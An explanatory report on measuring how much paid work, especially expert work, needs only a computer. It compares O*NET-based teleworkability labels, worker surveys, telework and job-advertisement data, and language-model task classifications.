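# How much expert work can be done from a computer

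## What counts as work that can be done from a computer?

Computer-executable work is paid work that someone can finish with a computer and an internet connection, without physically handling or visiting anything. Translating a contract and closing a company's accounts qualify, but drawing blood does not. Most occupations include both work that qualifies and work that doesn't, so it is hard to say how much of an economy's work can be done from a computer. Published estimates range from about a third to more than half. Much of that range comes from researchers using similar names for different questions.

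Most of the estimates start from O\*NET, a U.S. Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, activities and working conditions of almost 1,000 occupations. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) describes the usual method as following Alan Blinder's 2009 study of which American jobs could move offshore. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman asked in 2020 which jobs people could do from home. A team led by Tyna Eloundou later asked which tasks large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could speed up. All three studies follow roughly the same steps. They judge a description of what each occupation involves against some test, then add up the results across the workforce.

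### What O\*NET records

Release 31.0 of the database, from August 2026, has entries for 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements. A task statement is a short description of something a worker does, such as "Restock storage areas, replenishing items on shelves." Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, according to O\*NET's *Task Statements* documentation, so two occupations with similar work have separate statements in different words. Separate descriptions made jobs difficult to compare in the older Dictionary of Occupational Titles, and the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) recounts critics' complaints that it had no common language for different jobs. O\*NET deals with the problem by linking tasks to work activities that many occupations share. There are 2,087 detailed activities, grouped into 332 intermediate ones, which are grouped into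 41 general ones.

Workers supply most of the ratings. The U.S. Department of Labor sends questionnaires to people at randomly sampled businesses and covers about 200 occupations a year. In one O\*NET questionnaire, workers rate how important each of 41 general activities is to their job and what level of the activity the job requires. Another has 25 questions about working conditions, which cover the setting and its hazards, the pace, and dealings with other people.

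O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines three ratings for task statements. Importance runs from 1, "Not Important", to 5, "Extremely Important". Relevance is the percentage of workers in the occupation who rate the task as relevant to their own job. Frequency is how often workers do the task. A task is "core" if at least 67 percent of workers find it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more. All other rated tasks are "supplemental". O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations.

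The current O\*NET release has no separate measure of remote work. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) announced in September that a future release will expand the working-conditions part from 57 elements to 81, with remote work and screen exposure among the additions. Until then, researchers have to infer it. One dataset at ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan, contains a remote-work index based on questions such as how much a worker uses email, and a face-to-face index based on questions about personal discussions and physical proximity. This approach is reasonable but limited, because many people who send email all day still have to be at their workplace.

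Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, call O\*NET a gold-standard source, though they wrote for the centre that runs it and Lewis works there. Meisenbacher and colleagues are less positive. They count an average of 71 observations per occupation, from a single point in time, and the oldest occupation data in the release they used (29.1) dated from 2006. Duties like drawing blood will not have changed much since then, but the split between paper, telephone and screen surely has, and these estimates depend on that split. Any such error affects many studies, because 16 of the 19 studies of AI and work that Putka and colleagues reviewed use O\*NET in some way.

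### Four questions that sound alike

A job that "can be done from a computer" may mean one that the worker could do entirely from home. A job is teleworkable only if none of its essential duties requires hands-on work or being there in person, so a ward nurse's job does not qualify.

The same nurse also writes up patients' notes, a task that needs only a computer. The unit here is the task, so a job that can't be done entirely from a computer can still contain many tasks that can. O\*NET doesn't mark which tasks these are, so researchers have used human raters, language models or both to read the task statements and decide. Some decisions are difficult because a category can include both kinds of work. In *Working with AI*, a study of how people use Microsoft's chatbot, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that some intermediate activities include both physical and non-physical tasks,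 and they had to build a separate classifier to distinguish them.

A task may need nothing but a computer and still be too hard for AI, and AI can be useful in work that is plainly physical. Tomlinson and colleagues separated what the user wanted to get done from what the chatbot did. Their results suggest that AI mostly assists in occupations with a lot of physical work, such as repair and food preparation. For example, a mechanic can ask how to fit a part and then fit it. Researchers usually rate this potential as exposure, meaning how far a technology could speed up or perform an occupation's tasks. Eloundou's team counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. A task can meet that threshold even if AI can't do it alone, and exposure is not a forecast of job losses. Putka and colleagues also point out that the raters who produce many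 of these scores tend to know either the job or the AI, but seldom both.

The last question is whether the final result must wait for the task, however fast everything else goes. A task like this is a gating step. Gating steps are often physical steps, in which a person or machine must handle, observe or visit something. Some are not physical. For example, a missing signature on a permit can hold up a building site as long as a broken crane can. An occupation's task share, which the next few paragraphs construct, doesn't identify gating steps.

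### From tasks to shares

Suppose an occupation has n tasks. Give each task a score c, which is 1 if a computer and a connection suffice and 0 if they do not, and a weight w for how much the task counts. The occupation's weighted task share S is the total weight of its computer-executable tasks, divided by the total weight of all its tasks:

S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights, S is the fraction of tasks that pass, but few researchers weight tasks equally. The studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed measure exposure to AI rather than computer use, but they also average over tasks, and their weights vary widely. Eloundou's team counted core tasks double. Others weighted by importance, or by importance, relevance and frequency together. A 2026 study of how people use Anthropic's Claude models weighted each task by its share of the worker's time, which is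 probably how most readers would interpret such a figure. Its estimates of hours came from outside O\*NET, which does not collect them. O\*NET's *Task Categories* record how often a task is done, with seven possible answers from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more", but not how long it takes. If tasks were weighted by frequency alone, checking messages would count far more than surgery for a surgeon who operates once a day and checks messages every hour.

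The choice of weights can change S even when the work stays the same. Suppose a researcher spends 60 percent of her working time on three desk tasks (reading, analysing data and writing) and 40 percent on two laboratory bench tasks (preparing samples and running instruments). If the weights are shares of time, S is 0.6. If the weights are importance ratings, and people in her occupation rate the desk tasks 4, 3 and 3 and both bench tasks 5, the desk tasks have 10 of the 20 points and S is 0.5. O\*NET OnLine also converts ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a 3 becomes 50, a 4 becomes 75 and a 5 becomes 100. With those weights, the desk tasks have 175 of the 375 points and S is 0.47.

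The rule for converting a share into a classification matters even more. Under an "entirely from home" rule she counts as 0, because of her bench work. Under a "mostly digital" rule with a threshold of 60 percent she counts as 1, and her bench work disappears from the statistics. Under a time share she counts as 0.6. If she spent 59 percent of her time at the desk, she would drop to 0 under the threshold rule but only to 0.59 under the time share. Tomlinson and colleagues had a similar problem with their scores, which include only activities that make up at least 0.05 percent of chatbot use. They warn that the scores depend strongly on that cut-off, and that comparisons between occupations are more meaningful than the absolute numbers.

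To get from occupations to the whole economy, multiply each occupation's employment E by its average wage P and its task share S, add up the products, and divide by total wages:

W = (E₁P₁S₁ + E₂P₂S₂ + …) / (E₁P₁ + E₂P₂ + …)

W, the wage share, is the fraction of all wages paid for computer-executable work. Employment and pay data usually come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Tomlinson and colleagues, for instance, joined the bureau's occupational survey, which leaves out the self-employed, to O\*NET.

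Give the invented researcher a salary of $100,000 and two technicians who earn $50,000 each and spend a tenth of their time at a desk. The laboratory pays $200,000 in wages, and the three rules give these results:

| Rule | Researcher | Each technician | Share of the laboratory's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely from home | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mostly digital (60 percent or more) | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Share of time | 0.6 | 0.1 | 35% |

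Weighting the laboratory's workers equally instead of by pay would lower the time share to about 27 percent, because the person with the most desk work is also the highest paid. Estimates reported in newspapers as "35 percent of work" or "half of all work" could both come from this laboratory, even if everyone agreed on what its staff do all day.

### What pay and hours leave out

This report uses wages as a proxy for the value of work because they are what somebody pays for it. The textbook argument is that an employer keeps hiring until another worker would add no more than she costs, so pay ends up close to what the last person hired contributes. Real wages differ from this for reasons such as bargaining power, licensing rules and public pay scales. Wages also leave out benefits to people who don't pay for the work. The salary of someone who works on a vaccine does not rise with the number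 of people it protects, and unpaid care for a relative is counted as zero.

A salary pays for a whole job, and there is no way to tell from the salary alone how much each task is worth. W divides it among the tasks in proportion to their weights. If the weights are based on time, an hour of a surgeon's email counts as much as an hour of operating, though the hospital presumably pays the salary for the operations. W will therefore overstate the value of desk work when the scarce skill is physical, and understate it when the analysis is the hard part and the handling is routine.

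The time a task takes is a poor guide to how much a result depends on it. Suppose the invented researcher spends two hours a month loading samples into an instrument that then runs for three weeks. Those two hours are little more than one percent of her working time, so they hardly count in any weighting by hours, but her paper needs the measurement. Software that took over all her desk tasks would free 60 percent of her week, and she would still have to wait three weeks for the instrument. The measurement might also contradict her hypothesis, in which case much of the desk work based on that hypothesis would be discarded.

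S is an average, so a high score on one task offsets a low score on another, even though better writing can't make up for a missing measurement. Importance ratings help a little, since workers may well rate loading the instrument a 5. But 5 is the top of the scale, so a task that all the others depend on can get the same rating as several that are merely very useful. O\*NET's task files also don't record the order of tasks or how long one must wait for another. How much a step that others depend on limits total output depends on whether anything else can replace it, which varies with the kind of work.

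Putka and colleagues similarly object that most research on AI and jobs scores a job's parts and adds up the scores, although a job may not be the "sum of its parts". They think researchers have neglected how tasks depend on one another. They add that task lists leave out what psychologists call contextual performance, the conduct beyond a worker's own tasks that an organisation needs to function. They expect AI to affect this conduct less than it affects tasks, so studies based only on tasks may overstate its effect on jobs. Some of the 16 measures they propose for O\*NET would have several language models rate a job as a whole. Such ratings might reflect the fact that a nurse's notes make no sense without the ward round. They seem unlikely to reflect the fact that an instrument runs for three weeks, because that is specific to one project in one laboratory and a description of an occupation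 is too general to include it.

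## How many jobs can be done entirely from home?

The best-known estimate is that 37 percent of jobs in the United States can be done entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020) made this estimate in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* in the spring of 2020, when governments were closing workplaces to slow COVID-19 and needed to know who could keep working. They assessed whole jobs rather than single tasks. Many later researchers, including some who disagree with them, have used their occupation labels, so the details of their method affect later studies too.

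### Fifteen conditions

Dingel and Neiman, economists at the University of Chicago, used two O\*NET questionnaires, one on working conditions and one on general work activities. In the median occupation, about 25 people had answered each question. Dingel and Neiman picked 15 conditions from the questionnaires and ruled out any occupation that met at least one.

Seven of the conditions describe the setting. An occupation fails if its workers, on average, use email less than once a month, spend most of the day walking or running, or spend most of the day wearing protective equipment. It also fails if its workers, on average, deal with violent people, are exposed to infection, or are exposed to minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week. Finally, it fails if most of its workers work outdoors every day.

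The other eight conditions are activities. An occupation fails if its workers rate any of these as very important:

- general physical activity
- handling and moving objects
- controlling machines
- operating vehicles or other equipment
- repairing mechanical equipment
- repairing electronic equipment
- inspecting equipment, structures or materials
- performing for the public or working directly with it

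An occupation that meets none of the 15 conditions gets a 1, and every other occupation gets a 0. Dingel and Neiman combined these labels with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2018 figures for employment and pay in each occupation. The occupations with a 1 had 37 percent of jobs and, assuming that people in every occupation work the same number of hours, 46 percent of wages. Those shares imply that these occupations pay about 45 percent more, on average, than the rest.

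Many jobs fail several conditions at once. Considered separately, protective equipment would rule out 39 percent of jobs, time spent walking or running 29 percent, and work with the public 22 percent. Only 14 percent of jobs are in occupations that fail a single condition, which is usually work with the public.

As a check, Dingel and Neiman also went through the occupations by hand. Each of them gave every occupation a 0, a 0.5 or a 1 from their own general knowledge, and they averaged the two scores. They agreed with each other about 85 percent of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2020, Dingel and Neiman reported that the manual scores gave 32 percent of jobs and 42 percent of wages. This table has the results of both methods for the groups that include most expert work:

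| Occupation group | Share of jobs doable at home, from O\*NET surveys | Share from manual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Education and libraries | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Law | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Business and finance | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Management | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Life, physical and social science | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.05 | 0.06 |

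The two methods agree about computing and healthcare, where the answer is fairly obvious. They disagree most about engineering, which the manual method scores higher, and science, which the survey method scores higher. One reason for the gap in engineering is that engineering technicians score 0.17 on the survey method and 1 on the manual one. The manual score looks too high, because these technicians often test and maintain equipment.

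Some individual occupations also get odd results. Under the survey method, tax examiners, fundraisers and travel agents count as unable to work from home, while childcare workers, photographers and mail clerks count as able to. None of the 15 conditions covers caring for children, so childcare workers pass as long as they don't rate physical activity or working with the public as very important.

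### Is 37 percent an upper bound?

Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound on what is feasible, because they excluded only jobs with features that clearly rule out working from home and ignored features that merely make it difficult. In their example, the method classifies all but 2 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible while schools were teaching online. Reclassifying teachers as unable to do so would lower the estimate by about six percentage points, to around 31 percent.

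But the method also has errors that make the figure too low. Working with the public is enough to rule an occupation out, even though a travel agent, for example, can do that by telephone. This is the only condition that rules out 8.6 percent of jobs, which account for 6.3 percent of wages, so dropping it would raise the estimate to as much as 46 percent of jobs and 52 percent of wages. The true correction must be smaller, since many of these workers do have to meet customers in person. Still, debatable decisions about teachers and work with the public can move the estimate anywhere from 31 to 46 percent of jobs, so 37 percent is better read as a central guess than as a ceiling.

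The estimate also depends on the employment data. With the same labels, Dingel and Neiman got 41 percent for the United States when they used figures from the International Labour Organization, and economists at the Federal Reserve got 42 percent with a household survey. The 37 percent estimate uses a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, who work from home more than employees do, which probably explains some of the difference. An early version of the paper had 34 percent, until a reader found a coding error.

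Estimates for other countries are less reliable because they mostly reuse the American labels. By this method, fewer than a quarter of jobs in Mexico and Turkey can be done at home, compared with more than 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom. Dingel and Neiman compared some of their results with those of Fernando Saltiel, an economist who used surveys of workers in ten developing economies. Their estimates were 14 percent for Ghana and 21 percent for Laos, while his were about 5 and 9 percent. The same occupation can evidently involve more physical work, or less computer use, in a poorer country.

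*Who and how many can work from home?*, which did not use O\*NET, estimated that about 38 percent of Norwegian jobs could be done from home in 2019, close to the American estimate. People recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read the task descriptions in an international list of occupations and judged which tasks were possible at home. The researchers then combined these judgements with Norwegian employment data. The same judgements gave estimates from 24 to 51 percent depending on how the researchers treated uncertain cases, which is nearly the whole range of published estimates.

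### What workers say about their own jobs

All these methods give everyone in an occupation the same label. For *Work That Can Be Done from Home* (2020), Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues instead asked 24,924 people in the United States and the United Kingdom what percentage of the tasks in their main job they could do from home. They ran the surveys in March, April and May 2020, and gave examples to explain the scale, such as a waiter at 0 percent and a website designer at 100. The average answer was about 40 percent in both countries, and most people gave an answer above 0 and below 100.

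The answers varied a great deal among people who do similar work. Occupation, industry, region and survey month together explained only about 26 percent of the variation. The researchers used broad categories, with 23 groups of occupations and 22 industries, and narrower ones would explain more. But they also found wide variation within narrow occupations such as accountants and customer service representatives.

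Some of the remaining variation must be noise. People may have misread the question or answered carelessly, and a few group averages look too high, such as 24 percent for cleaning and maintenance workers, whose median answer was 1 percent. Adams-Prassl and colleagues reply that the results were nearly identical across countries and survey rounds. For example, the occupation averages in the two countries had a correlation of 0.96. This shows that the averages are reliable, but not that individual answers are, because two large samples would give similar averages even if some people answered carelessly. Better evidence comes from their earlier work, in which these answers helped to predict who lost their job in the pandemic, even after allowing for occupation and industry. So at least some of the variation is real, though nobody knows how much.

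The survey also shows why a yes-or-no label works poorly for mixed jobs. Among engineers and architects, 6 percent said they could do everything from home and 4 percent said they could do nothing, so either label would be wrong for the other 90 percent. Among scientists, the figures were 6 and 13 percent, leaving 81 percent in between. The average share of work that office and administrative workers could do from home was almost the same as for engineers, about 54 percent, but many of them were close to 0 or 100. A yes-or-no label therefore suits office workers fairly well, and the main risk is giving someone the wrong one.

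The 0.54 for science in the table above, for example, means that 54 percent of scientists are in occupations with a 1 and the others are in occupations with a 0. It doesn't mean that scientists can do 54 percent of their work at home. As with the invented researcher in the previous section, the figure leaves out the desk work of everyone with a 0 and the site visits of everyone with a 1.

These errors partly cancel out. Computing workers said they could do 68 percent of their tasks from home on average, but the label counts all their work as doable from home. Healthcare practitioners said 25 percent, but the label counts almost none of their work. This helps explain why the overall share of jobs labeled as doable from home, 37 percent, is so close to the average share of tasks that workers reported, about 40 percent. The agreement supports using the label for a national total, but gives much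 less support for using it for any one profession.

No more than 16 percent of workers in any occupation group said they could do all their tasks at home. That includes computing, where Dingel and Neiman put the share of jobs that can be done entirely from home at 100 percent. Many people who answered 90 or 95 percent were probably thinking of a monthly meeting or a broken laptop, which hardly ties their jobs to an office. But the answers suggest that many of the jobs Dingel and Neiman score as 1 have at least a small part that people do in person.

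### Two indexes with different histories

The labels can also be tested against past data. In *The Ability to Work Remotely*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Langemeier and Tito (2021) calculated two indexes for every period from July 2003 to February 2020. The first, "no physical presence", uses Dingel and Neiman's conditions. The second, "remote communications", follows a method by Laura Montenovo and colleagues and counts an occupation as remote if its workers make heavy use of email, the telephone or memos.

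In early 2020 the two indexes were fairly close, at 42 percent of workers for no physical presence and almost 50 percent for remote communications. But the no-physical-presence index had risen slowly from 35 percent in 2003, while the remote-communications index had started below 10 percent.

Langemeier and Tito see some evidence for the remote-communications index in a 2004 survey that found 15 percent of workers working remotely. For that year, the remote-communications index was 16.5 percent and the no-physical-presence index was 34.6 percent. This isn't very strong evidence, since the survey measured how many people worked remotely and the indexes are supposed to measure how many could. The remote-communications index also stopped matching the share of people working from home, which by their account hardly changed before the pandemic while the index roughly tripled from its 2004 level.

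The remote-communications index mostly tracked the spread of email, which reached site managers and ward nurses as well as accountants. The no-physical-presence index is more relevant here because it concerns whether the worker has to be in a particular place. But it doesn't capture improvements in the technology for doing the rest of the job remotely. Someone whose job involved no physical activity in 2003 might still have needed a filing cabinet in the office or software licensed only for use there, so the 35 percent figure for that year is probably too high.

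Technology either reduced the fall in hours worked in 2020 considerably or made almost no difference, depending on which index of remote work one uses. Langemeier and Tito estimated how fast hours would have fallen if occupations had been only as remote as they were in 2004. Hours actually fell at an annual rate of 36.5 percent in the second quarter of 2020. The estimated rate was 42.1 percent with the 2004 remote-communications index and 36.6 percent with the 2004 no-physical-presence index. How far remote work protected output is a separate question, which depends on how well one kind of work can replace another.

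### What people actually do

The spring of 2020 was the closest thing to an experiment. Dingel and Neiman cite a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and Karel Mertens in which 35 percent of American respondents were working entirely from home in May. That is very close to the 37 percent of jobs that Dingel and Neiman estimate can be done entirely from home. But the survey measures how many people could keep working at home for a while, and some of them were doing only part of their usual job. A chemist writing up old results, for example, could work entirely from home even though her experiments had stopped.

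Most people who switched to working from home have gone back to the workplace for at least part of the week. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 22.4 percent of people at work did some telework in the week of the survey, and 10.5 percent did all their hours that way. The latest overall rate, from the Bureau's *22.6 percent of workers teleworked in March 2026* (2026), is almost the same. The Bureau also found that telework made up 15.5 percent of all hours Americans worked in 2025. A separate survey by Jose Maria Barrero, Nick Bloom and Steven Davis found a similar rate of fully remote work, 11 percent of full-time employees in May 2026. That figure comes from FRED's *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), a data series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's website.

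The next table compares three kinds of evidence for five expert groups: Dingel and Neiman's survey-based labels, the 2020 answers Adams-Prassl and colleagues collected, and the Bureau's telework rates for 2025. All figures are percentages.

| Occupation group | Jobs doable at home | Average share of tasks doable at home | Workers who could do all tasks at home | Teleworked at all, 2025 | Teleworked all hours, 2025 |
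|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100 | 68 | 16 | 65.4 | 36.1 |
| Law | 97 | 54 | 6 | 52.7 | 19.5 |
| Architecture and engineering | 61 | 55 | 6 | 37.7 | 13.5 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54 | 44 | 6 | 34.0 | 10.6 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5 | 25 | 4 | 13.1 | 5.0 |

Computing stands out because more than a third of its workers teleworked all their hours in 2025, although only 16 percent had said in 2020 that they could do all their tasks at home. One explanation is that people and employers learned how to work remotely. Adams-Prassl and colleagues found early signs of this: the average share of tasks that people could do from home rose by about five percentage points between March and May 2020 within the same occupation groups. Another is that the 2025 figure covers a single week, and teleworking for one week is easier than doing the whole job from home.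 A scientist can telework all her hours during a week of writing and return to the bench on Monday.

In healthcare, 13.1 percent of practitioners did some telework, while Dingel and Neiman consider 5 percent of jobs doable entirely from home. A doctor who holds video appointments on Fridays does some telework but has a job that fails their test, so a count of whole jobs leaves out this remote work too.

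Job advertisements show in more detail what employers allow. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 600 million advertisements posted in five English-speaking countries between January 2014 and June 2026. They had people label 10,000 short passages by whether they offered remote work at least one day a week, then trained a small language model on those labels to classify the rest. In the United States, the share of advertisements offering this rose from about 3.5 percent in 2019 to between 9 and 10 percent in mid-2026. In the United Kingdom, it reached almost 17 percent.

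The model matched the human labels 98 percent of the time, but because offers of remote work are rare, even a low error rate on the other passages produces many false alarms. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 63 percent of the passages the model flagged were real offers, compared with 55 percent for the best general-purpose AI model they tested. The real figure is probably higher than 63 percent, since the researchers deliberately included confusing passages in the test, such as advertisements for nursing homes. The model also likely misses some remote jobs, because many employers allow remote work without mentioning it. The estimated levels of remote work are therefore rough, but the differences between occupations look sound and closely match those in a government survey of workers.

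Those differences match Dingel and Neiman's labels only loosely. In 2025, the average share of American advertisements offering remote work was 16 percent in occupations labeled 1 and 4 percent in occupations labeled 0. But the ranges overlap widely, from nearly 0 to 59 percent for occupations labeled 1 and from 0 to 38 percent for those labeled 0. About a third of advertisements for travel agents, who are labeled 0, offer remote work, while advertisements for kindergarten teachers, who are labeled 1, are among the least likely to offer it. Hansen and colleagues suggest that online teaching exhausted staff and that schools dropped it as soon as they could. That is a good reason to prefer the lower, recoded figure of around 31 percent for normal times.

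Whether a job is advertised as remote depends more on the employer than on the occupation. Hansen and colleagues compared companies' advertisements for particular occupations and found that the company explained 69 percent of the variation in remote offers and the occupation 24 percent. In 2025, for example, General Motors offered remote work in about 36 percent of its advertisements for engineers, Ford in 16 percent, Honda in 6.5 percent and Tesla in almost none. Honda's figure had been about 33 percent in 2022.

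Hansen and colleagues conclude that in many occupations it is misleading to treat suitability for remote work as purely a matter of technology. They are right about working arrangements, which they measured, but their finding doesn't show that the physical content of the work is equally flexible. An engineer at Honda did not need to touch many more car parts in 2025 than in 2022, and nothing about the work stops Tesla's engineers from doing their calculations at home. The differences came from what the companies wanted. Actual telework is therefore a poor measure of how much work needs only a computer. It will usually be too low, because employers bring people in for reasons such as supervision, training and habit.

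The federal government ordered its staff back to their workplaces in early 2025. The share of federal employees who teleworked fell from 40 percent to 12 percent in fiscal 2025, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal telework participation fell 73% in fiscal 2025, OPM report says* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys workers rather than agencies, puts the share at 19.5 percent for 2025.

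The share of people who say they could work at home has not collapsed. In October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* gave an estimate for 2024–25 almost identical to Dingel and Neiman's. The match is partly luck, because "could work at home" is a looser test than doing the entire job there, and the Bureau's figure leaves out the self-employed. Still, the Bureau's figure is more than 1.5 times the share who telework in a given week.

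## What share of single tasks needs only a computer?

A yes-or-no label for a whole job leaves out either its desk work or its physical work. Several research groups avoid this by labeling each O\*NET task statement separately. There are almost 19,000 statements, so the groups used language models to label them. Their estimates of the share of tasks that need only a computer range from 34 percent to about 58 percent. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in what they asked the models, because much expert work requires someone to be present but not to handle anything.

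### How a model labels a task

For each task statement, a program sends the model that statement, the occupation title and a set of instructions. The model sends back a yes or a no with a short reason.

The estimated share depends heavily on what counts as a physical task. To identify tasks a chatbot can't perform itself, Tomlinson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether each of 18,796 tasks requires "touching or moving objects or people". Typing and using a mouse don't count. They gave the model four worked examples. An electrician working from a ladder and a nurse practitioner stitching a wound are doing physical tasks, while a software developer correcting errors and a chief executive directing company policy are not.

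Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) reused these labels in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a study of how measurement choices change AI exposure scores. Of the 18,183 tasks they could match to their own data, 42.4 percent were physical and 57.6 percent were not. The physical share would stay between 41 and 44 percent even if all, or none, of the 613 unmatched tasks were physical.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) measures how easily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for good results. Because the practice happens in software, the paper first applies a similar filter, removing every task that requires "substantial physical interaction with the material world". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash removed 43.9 percent of 17,893 tasks, leaving about 56 percent. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3,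 flagged 42.8 and 43.5 percent for removal.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used a stricter test in 2025. It counted a task as remote if a worker could do it entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. It had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task, and the model labeled 34 percent as remote.

OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o label tasks as digital or non-digital for *GDPval*, a test of how well AI does professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They used the labels to decide which occupations to include in the test.

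| Source | What the model had to decide | Model | Tasks without the physical or in-person part | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Can a worker do the task remotely? | GPT-4o | 34% | The article's author read a small random sample |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Does it require substantial physical interaction? | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | Two other models |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Does it require touching or moving objects or people? | GPT-5 | 58% | Two people, 200 tasks |
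| Patwardhan and colleagues | Is the task digital? | GPT-4o | Used only to classify occupations | Older measures of job content |

### Being there without touching anything

The two physical tests gave almost the same result, although their wording differs. Tomlinson and colleagues count a task as physical if it requires any touching. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink don't count it as physical if someone can do it "primarily through digital means", even if it involves a little handling. Their test should therefore find fewer physical tasks, but it found slightly more. Perhaps few task statements mix physical and digital work closely enough for the wording to matter, or perhaps the models aren't sensitive enough to the difference in wording. Mixed tasks may matter more for Epoch AI's result, since a task that needs even one site visit can't be done entirely from home.

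Both results differ from Epoch's 34 percent by more than 20 percentage points, or over 4,000 task statements on a list this long. Many of those statements probably describe work that people do in person without handling anything, such as supervising a crew or watching a process run.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's occupation scores suggest which occupations have such tasks. A task that fails their physical test scores zero, so an occupation can score well only if many of its tasks pass. Mental health counselors, family therapists, railroad conductors, air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators all score above the median occupation. A therapist can see clients by video, perhaps with some loss. A reactor operator spends much of the shift reading instruments, but does so in a control room wired to the plant, and a conductor has to be on the train.

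Counting these tasks as computer work makes sense in a study of what software could learn, since software could read the same instruments, but it makes less sense in a study of what a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection. A figure of 56 or 58 percent therefore includes a lot of work that nobody does from home now and that employers would have to redesign before anyone could.

Tasks that involve conversation are the hardest to classify, because the answer depends on how much loss of quality people will accept. The Epoch AI article uses this to explain why so few occupations looked fully remote, when Dingel and Neiman had found that people could do 37 percent of jobs at home. During the pandemic, people accepted online versions of services they would normally want in person, whereas the Epoch labels concern work that AI agents might take over in ordinary times.

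Mouchel and colleagues added a rule for this case to their instructions for rating how far AI could speed up a task. Their models had to rate a task as unexposed if more than half of it is physical or depends on in-person contact that text can't replace. General pediatricians scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 in the 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou's team. Court reporters scored 0.21, down from 0.96. Mouchel and colleagues say the biggest falls were in occupations with physical constraints or real-time interaction. But they also changed the models and updated the rest of the instructions, so the rule may explain only part of the drop.

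The age of the model might also explain some of the gap between 34 and 58 percent. GPT-4o is older than the models behind the two higher figures, and none of these researchers put both questions to the same model. But GPT-4o's ratings do not always seem strict. When Patwardhan and colleagues used it to identify digital tasks, it classified enough of a registered nurse's tasks as digital for nursing to count as a predominantly digital occupation.

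### How far labelers agree

Two people labeled a random sample of 200 tasks as a check on the GPT-5 labels. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, the model agreed with one of them on 183 tasks and with the other on 184, while the two people agreed with each other on 181. Some of that agreement is luck. If 42 percent of tasks are physical, two people who label at random in those proportions will still match on about 51 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by setting chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. For the two people it is

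(0.905 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.80

and for the model and each person it is 0.82 and 0.84. The model could hardly do much better, because when two careful readers disagree about one task in ten, there is no settled answer for it to match.

Errors of this size have little effect on a national figure, since mistakes in opposite directions cancel over thousands of tasks. They matter more for a single occupation. The average occupation has about 20 task statements, so one or two labels are likely to be doubtful, and changing one label moves the occupation's share by about five percentage points, so a difference between 55 and 60 percent for two professions means very little.

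Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also compared three models with each other, and each pair gave the same answer about whether a task is physical on 93.6 to 95.3 percent of tasks. This is weaker evidence than the human check, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. Tomlinson and colleagues note that GPT-4o's training data very likely included O\*NET itself. Agreement with two human readers is also limited evidence, because someone reading a one-line task statement may not know what the work involves on an ordinary day.

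Agreement is much lower when the question is about AI. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a 2026 working paper by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico, who had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate exposure using the instructions from Eloundou's team. The models' labels matched only 57 to 73 percent of the time. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, so the choice of model alone could more than triple the result.

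Raters assign exposure labels by imagining what AI could do, including with software that nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues attribute most of the difference between their ratings and the 2023 ones to tasks that AI could speed up only with such software or with the ability to interpret images. In the 2023 ratings, 41.4 percent of tasks fall in this class, compared with 12 to 24 percent in the newer study, depending on which of its seven models did the rating.

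The researcher then has to decide how much a task in this class should count, and data can't determine this. Using the 2023 labels, Mouchel and colleagues counted the American workers in occupations with a score above 0.5. The total is 5.5 million if tasks in this class count for nothing and 74.1 million if they count fully.

Measures of exposure seem to agree more than they do because they all give low scores to physical work. Across occupations, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index has a correlation of 0.91 with the main 2023 exposure measure, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they left out the tasks that failed the physical test, the correlation fell to 0.38. The index's correlation with the 2023 scores from human raters fell from 0.85 to slightly below zero. So the indexes mostly match in giving masons and dishwashers low scores, but differ in how they score office work.

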